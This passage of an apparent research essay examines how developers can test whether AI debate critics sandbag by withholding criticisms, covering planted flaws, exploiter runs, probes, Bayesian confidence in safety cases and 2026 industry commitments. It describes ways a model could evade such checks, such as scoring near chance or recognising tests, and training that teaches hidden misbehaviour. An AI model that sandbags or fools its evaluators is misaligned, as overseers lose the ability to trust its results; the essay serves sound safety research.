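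A test can be misleading at one model size and useful at another. One example is checking for scores well below chance, which doctors do to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on a two-choice test gets about half the answers right, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. This check wouldn't detect small models that underperform by always choosing the answer in the same position, and a capable model could evade it by aiming for a score near chance.

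Nearly all experiments on this problem study what *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* calls developer-induced sandbagging. They can therefore show how detection changes with model size, but not at what size a model would start to sandbag on its own.

Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write better critiques but also produce answers that are harder to criticise. For debate, it matters which of these effects grows faster. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than reviewers did. However, this was mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to escape notice than one from a weak model. The ratings therefore overstate the evidence that stronger attackers write subtler backdoors.

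If answers gradually exceed critics' ability to check them, the catch rate will fall steadily, as in the worked example, and testers can anticipate the decline. The rate could drop more sharply if the proposer learns a reliable method for building obfuscated arguments. Engels and colleagues mention that the trend could also break if advanced debaters start working together to deceive the judge.

It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate smoothly from weaker models to slightly stronger ones with similar training if the concern is that the critic lacks ability or has trained badly. A trend from earlier models is weak evidence about a critic that might withhold criticisms, because perhaps none of those models had both the skill and a reason to do so.

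### Predicting the next model's scores

A developer can test its extrapolations by having testers record predictions before the next model finishes training. They predict a range for the model's catch rate in each class, the gain from an exploiter run, the elicitation gap, and the share of flaws the model names in private but not in debate. They give the predictions to someone outside the team, then run the tests and compare the results. Without this record, testers could choose whichever curve best fits the new model.

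The predicted range has to be narrow enough that the next model's score could plausibly fall outside it. A range of 57% to 87% would probably contain the score even if the critic's skill had nothing to do with general ability. Testers should also check whether the fitted line predicts better than assuming the next model will score the same as the last one.

Suppose a reviewer initially gives a trend a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable trend would predict correctly 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would be right by luck 50% of the time. Five correct predictions in a row would raise the reviewer's confidence in the trend to about 95%, while one wrong prediction would offset nearly three correct ones. If the predicted range were so narrow that an unreliable trend would be right only 20% of the time, two correct predictions would be enough to reach the same confidence. But 20 scores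 from one model shouldn't count as 20 predictions, because a single change in training could move them all.

Without waiting for five new releases, developers can apply the same debate training to several sizes of model from one family and predict the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. They can also predict each older model's results from those of the models before it, although testers who already know the results may tune the method to fit them. Building a silent critic at each size would show whether the detection tests get worse as models get stronger. This is more relevant to withholding than a trend in ordinary catch rates.

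Correct predictions are much weaker evidence that no break is coming. If each new generation has the same chance of starting to withhold, then after five generations without a case, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is still 45%. Getting the limit below 10% would take 29 such generations, more than any developer will have. A generation counts only if the tests could have detected withholding.

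The developer should therefore use extrapolation to decide how much testing a new model needs, but still run the quicker tests on it. Planted flaws, private questions and fine-tuning on a few good critiques take far less time than a full set of exploiter runs. If any score falls outside its predicted range, the developer should repeat the full tests on the new model before relying on the older results. This applies to surprisingly good scores too, since a critic that suddenly catches 98% of planted flaws may have learned to recognise which flaws were planted.

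## Combining the results into an argument before deployment

After testing, the developer has to combine the different results into an argument that neither debater could gain more than δ by playing differently. A reviewer then has to decide how much to believe that claim. Passing several tests is weak evidence if the same fault could have produced every pass, so the developer and the reviewer both need to know what each test can miss.

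### The tests side by side

| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it misses | Works without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves and checkpoint cross-play | Training that is unfinished or going in circles | Moves that no checkpoint ever tried | Yes, but it can't tell good debating from fooling the judge |
| Exploiter against a frozen debater | Reward that a different debater could win | Moves that the exploiter avoids too | Yes for reward; telling real flaws from tricks takes extra checking |
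| Planted flaws | A low catch rate on known kinds of flaw | Subtler flaws, and a critic that recognises the test | Yes, since the planters know what they changed, but the originals must be sound |
| Expert audit of ordinary debates | Missed errors that nobody planted | Errors the experts miss as well | Yes, but the experts have to supply the answers |
| Stronger elicitation | Ability that debate training left unused | Ability that no method draws out | Partly; the strongest methods need an answer key |
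| Trusted model's best-of-n score | A critic that does worse than an older model | Withholding by a critic that stays above that score | Yes, with planted flaws |
| Private questions | Flaws the critic names in private but not in debate | Concealment in both settings | Yes |
| Probes | Signs that the critic knows of a flaw it denies | Lies unlike those the probe was trained on | Yes to run, but training usually needs labels |
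| Critics built to stay silent | Tests that can't detect withholding | Natural withholding of a different kind | Yes, since the builders know what they hid |
| Predictions from weaker models | A sudden departure from the trend | Withholding that leaves the scores on trend | Only if the underlying test does |

A debater passes many of these tests when testers find nothing, such as when the exploiter gains no reward or the private answers match the debate. A model that always withholds its ability can produce those results without trying. It can't pass a planted-flaw test that way, because the critic has to find the flaw. But a critic that performs well only when it recognises a test can pass on planted flaws and still do badly in an audit of ordinary debates. A developer therefore needs a test that demands good performance, a search for hidden ability, and an audit of debates that nobody set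 up as a test.

Safety cases that argue from inability have a similar weakness. A template by Goemans and colleagues (2024), for example, argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks and couldn't carry out new kinds. This argument depends on the model scoring poorly on hacking tasks, which a sandbagging model would also do. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability tests were enough for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. A debate-based case is a little better protected against sandbagging, since some of its evidence has to be good scores.

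### What three passes are worth

Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that a debater is competitive rather than withholding. Suppose also that a competitive debater passes a given test 95% of the time and a withholding one 50%. Each independent pass then multiplies the odds that the debater is competitive by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. After one pass, the chance that it is competitive is 1.9/2.9, or 66%. After three, the odds are 1.9³ = 6.9 to 1, or about 87%.

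That calculation fails if one hidden cause determines all three results. For example, the withholding debater might pass all three tests if it recognises the testers' style and fail all three if it doesn't. The second and third passes then add no information, so the chance stays at 66%.

Real cases will usually fall in between. Suppose a withholding debater has a 40% chance of recognising the tests. If it does, it passes each one 95% of the time, as a competitive debater would; otherwise it passes each one 20% of the time. Its overall chance of passing any single test is still 50% (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50).

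| Evidence | Chance that the debater is competitive |
|---|---|
| One pass | 66% |
| Three independent passes | 87% |
| Three passes, with a 40% chance that a withholding debater recognises the tests | 71% |
| A hundred passes, with the same 40% chance | 71% |
| Three passes decided by one hidden cause | 66% |

The chance that a debater isn't withholding levels off as it passes more tests, because a long run of passes rules out only the withholding debaters that don't recognise the tests. Let r be the probability that a withholding debater recognises them. If the debater was equally likely to be withholding or not before testing, no number of passes can raise the chance above 1/(1 + r), so reaching 95% requires r to be about 5% or less. A developer in this position should make the tests harder to recognise before adding more.

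A failure counts for more than a pass. It multiplies the odds that the debater is competitive by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, so nearly four independent passes are needed to cancel it. But even a competitive debater has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three tests, and a 34% chance of failing at least one of eight. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand how to treat a single failure. It could, for example, repeat the test once on new material and count both results. For an ambiguous sign of misalignment, UK AISI suggests running many variations of the same case to see whether the sign persists, but lists how to do this as an open question.

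These figures also leave out the possibility that the debater's training fell short. If the reviewer considers that equally likely at the start, and such a debater also passes half the time, three independent passes give only a 77% probability that the debater is competitive.

### Choosing tests that don't fail together

The developer can first list causes that could make several tests wrong at once. If the same people plant every flaw, the critic can find the flaws just by learning those people's habits. If the exploiter and the fine-tuned critic are both made from the model under test, both may avoid the same moves. A persistent weakness in the judge affects every score that depends on its verdicts. For each cause, there should be at least one test that it doesn't affect. For example, exploiters made from another developer's model probably won't share the tested model's reasons for withholding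 moves, and an expert audit doesn't depend on the judge.

Running every test on the same set of silent critics shows whether the tests miss the same ones. For example, planted flaws might expose 30 of 40 silent critics. An exploiter might also expose 30, but only 2 of the 10 that planted flaws missed, which brings the total to 32. If the two tests failed independently, the expected total would be about 37 or 38. An expert audit might expose only 16 of the 40 but include 7 of the 10 that planted flaws missed, for a total of 37. The audit would then be the better second test, even though it exposes far fewer critics on its own. However, 10 missed critics is a small sample, so this comparison could easily be misleading.

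### How much confidence the whole case deserves

Competitiveness is the first of the four claims in a debate-based safety case, and a reviewer has to judge all four together. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to do this for part of the template by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in which reviewers check whether the argument is logically sound, assess how likely its parts are to be true, and identify what doubts remain after people have tried hard to refute it.

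Barrett and colleagues distinguish a probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. A developer might claim that the proposer lies on at most 2% of questions and be 70% confident in that claim, or claim at most 10% and be 90% confident. The 10% claim is easier to defend but may not be enough to justify the deployment. Buhl and colleagues treat each claim in their safety case sketch as true or false, but recommend using probabilities in a real safety case.

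The fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined had seven components, all of which had to be true. They combined the probabilities in two ways:

- **Product:** multiply the confidence in each component, which assumes that the components are independent.
- **Sum of doubts:** add up the doubt about each component and subtract the total from 1. This gives a safe lower limit even if the components aren't independent.

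By either method, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95, and 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%). Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be very hard to reach, and even harder for a complete safety case.

In a debate-based safety case, 95% confidence in each of the four claims gives about 80% confidence in the whole case. If three independent passes leave the reviewer 87% sure that the debaters are competitive, confidence in the whole case can't exceed 87%, even if the other three claims are certain. So the tests described here could contribute usefully to a safety case, but they are nowhere near enough for a deployment where failure would be catastrophic.

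Confidence in a conclusion can rise when different arguments support it. Two arguments that each deserve 80% confidence give 96% if they fail independently, but still only 80% if they fail for the same reason. Buhl and colleagues hope that combining independent arguments might produce a decent safety case even when each argument has flaws. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), a report by Balesni and colleagues, suggests that a developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't cause serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it. In an accompanying post, *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, the researchers acknowledged that their sketch lacked crucial details. The argument from safeguards is probably the most useful for a debate developer, since a sealed datacentre limits harm whether or not the critic is trying.

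To obtain the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. Their version uses language models as the experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. In a safety case about whether a model conceals flaws, the panel shouldn't include that model or its close relatives, because they might share its blind spots or its reasons for concealment. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to establish numerical confidence, but thought that trying to estimate it could still improve a safety case.

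### How a reviewer would attack the case

Developers have an incentive to find an argument that their system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that this can lead to motivated reasoning. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer on the related problem that some failures are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

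Such a reviewer could start with the records. If the developer reports three passes, the earlier calculation gives 87%. But if the debater also failed a fourth test, the correct figure is 41%. The reviewer should ask for the full list of runs, including abandoned ones, and check that the developer set the pass marks before it had the results.

Next the reviewer can look for mismatches between the tests and the deployment. For example, the planted-flaw debates may have used a model judge while people will judge the real ones, or every test paper may have been about statistics while the company wants research on monitoring. Buhl and colleagues' sketch covers only the agent in the datacentre. A developer who tested only that agent's debates still needs separate arguments for the copy that answers developers' questions and for the claim that the two copies don't create additional risk together.

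Some attacks would succeed even against perfectly competitive debaters. In prover-estimator debate, a proposer could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each step looks valid but the conclusion is false. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't rule this out. A reviewer who accepts the evidence on competitiveness still has to check whether the debate's rules reward the truth.

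There will be more doubts than anyone has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues would rank them by their effect on confidence, their effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that they are true and the effort needed to resolve them. A crude version multiplies the chance by the loss of confidence and divides by the days of work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the critic recognises planted flaws. If it does, confidence would fall by 21 points, and checking would take ten days, so this doubt scores about 0.6 points a day. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the testers used the wrong judge prompt. That would lower confidence by 40 points but take only one day to check, so it scores 2 points a day. The reviewer should check the prompt first, although the other doubt has a larger expected loss of confidence.

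### A procedure to agree on in advance

1. **Fix the pass marks.** Before testing, the developer writes down δ, the honest win rate and the catch rate for every class of question, along with the number of debates and the rule for repeating a test. It gives a dated copy to the reviewer.
2. **Seal some of the tests.** The developer keeps one set of planted flaws for everyday work and several others for decisions. Different people plant the sealed sets, and nobody involved in training sees them. If each class needs 150 flaws and the developer might need three attempts, it needs 450 sealed flaws per class.
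3. **Give outsiders enough access to repeat the work.** They need the frozen weights of both debaters, earlier checkpoints, training transcripts and the exact judge. They also need enough compute to train an exploiter of their own, since reading the developer's exploiter results won't show what its exploiters failed to try.
4. **Report every run.** The safety case lists each test, its date, the model version and the result. An exploiter run that stopped early because of a software fault still belongs in the list.
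5. **State the consequences.** The developer decides before testing which results lead to retraining, a narrower deployment or withdrawal of the claim.
6. **Check that the company follows the plan.** Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside verification that the deployment really works as the safety case describes, including the datacentre resets and the continued training.

The agreed consequences might look like this:

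| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A new critic gains more than δ by exposing real flaws | Retrain the critic and use a new sealed set |
| A new critic gains more than δ by fooling the judge | Repair the judge or the rules before any retraining |
| The catch rate is too low in one class of question | Remove that class from the deployment |
| The limit on the error rate rises from 2% to 10% | Shorten each run |
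| The critic repeatedly names flaws in private on one topic and omits them in debate, before a judge who would have accepted them | Withdraw the claim that the critic is competitive |
| The debater fails a sealed test again after retraining | Withdraw the claim and rely on other safeguards |
| Someone finds that test material leaked into training | Discard the affected results and pause the deployment |

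Shortening runs can compensate for a much higher error rate. In the earlier example, a 200-action run with a 2% error rate had a 0.7% chance of including the ten bad actions needed for sabotage. If the error rate were 10%, the developer could reduce that chance to about 0.5% by cutting the run to 40 actions. Both figures assume that errors are independent.

### Why retraining against a failed test spoils it

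If a critic misses 120 of 300 planted flaws and is then trained on those 120, its score will probably rise. But the test can no longer show whether the critic has become better at finding flaws in general or has learned what this set of flaws looks like.

Retraining a model that withholds can be worse than useless if it only teaches the model to pass the test. Suppose 100 withholding critics fail a test, and retraining stops 50 of them from withholding, teaches 30 to pass this test while they continue to withhold elsewhere, and has no effect on 20. Eighty now pass, and 30 of those, or 38%, still withhold. A reviewer who sees only the final pass can't tell these 30 from the 50 that stopped withholding.

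There is some evidence that training can hide a fault in this way. In its agenda, UK AISI cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which training against a model's hidden bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse, and asks whether the result replicates. It also cites Baker and colleagues, who found that some ways of supervising a model's process led to cheating that was increasingly hard to spot. UK AISI suggests that developers who fix the cheating they notice are likely to leave the less visible kinds in place.

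Choosing critics by their test results can spoil a test even if nobody trains on it. If a withholding critic passes half the time and the developer tries up to five versions until one passes, there is a 97% chance that one will pass. If the critic was equally likely to be withholding or not, such a pass raises the chance that it isn't to only 51%. Retrying on sealed sets causes the same problem. If each set has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an inadequate critic, three attempts give up to a 14% chance of a wrong pass, so the developer should lower the allowed chance per attempt to about 1.7% to keep the total at about 5%.

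After a failure, the developer can still train on the flaws that the critic missed. It then has to reserve that set of flaws for routine development and base the next decision on a sealed set from different planters. The developer should never use probe alarms or mismatches with private answers as training targets, because those tests may have no good replacements.

### What developers now say they require

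Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for AI need new foundations. Car and aircraft makers have standards that set how much assurance a given risk requires. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no equivalent, which leaves each developer to decide when it has done enough. By then, according to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

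OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

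Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble the procedure above. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese news site, another member of staff writes a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and a newly discovered problem that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

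The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two guidelines relevant to debate. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders also shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The second guideline protects a test from training much as a sealed set does. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

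In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that a list of known risks leaves out unknown ones. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in use, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and security because, it says, it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company's leaders later proposed that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, according to a Greek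 news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI left open who would enforce this.

Outside access has begun, on limited terms. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, to assess four claims:

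- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims complement each other, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might still visibly misbehave in ordinary work. But both depend on the fourth claim, since neither tests nor ordinary work would reveal subversion that can't be detected.

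METR will be able to sample checkpoints and run its own elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is close to what a reviewer of debaters would need. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Critics, including three former OpenAI safety researchers, say this is far less than the employee-level access Altman promised. None of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices.

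No published safety case for a real system appears to rely on debate. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is hypothetical. The safeguards in OpenAI's guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring, and none of them requires the company to show that a critic is playing as well as it can.
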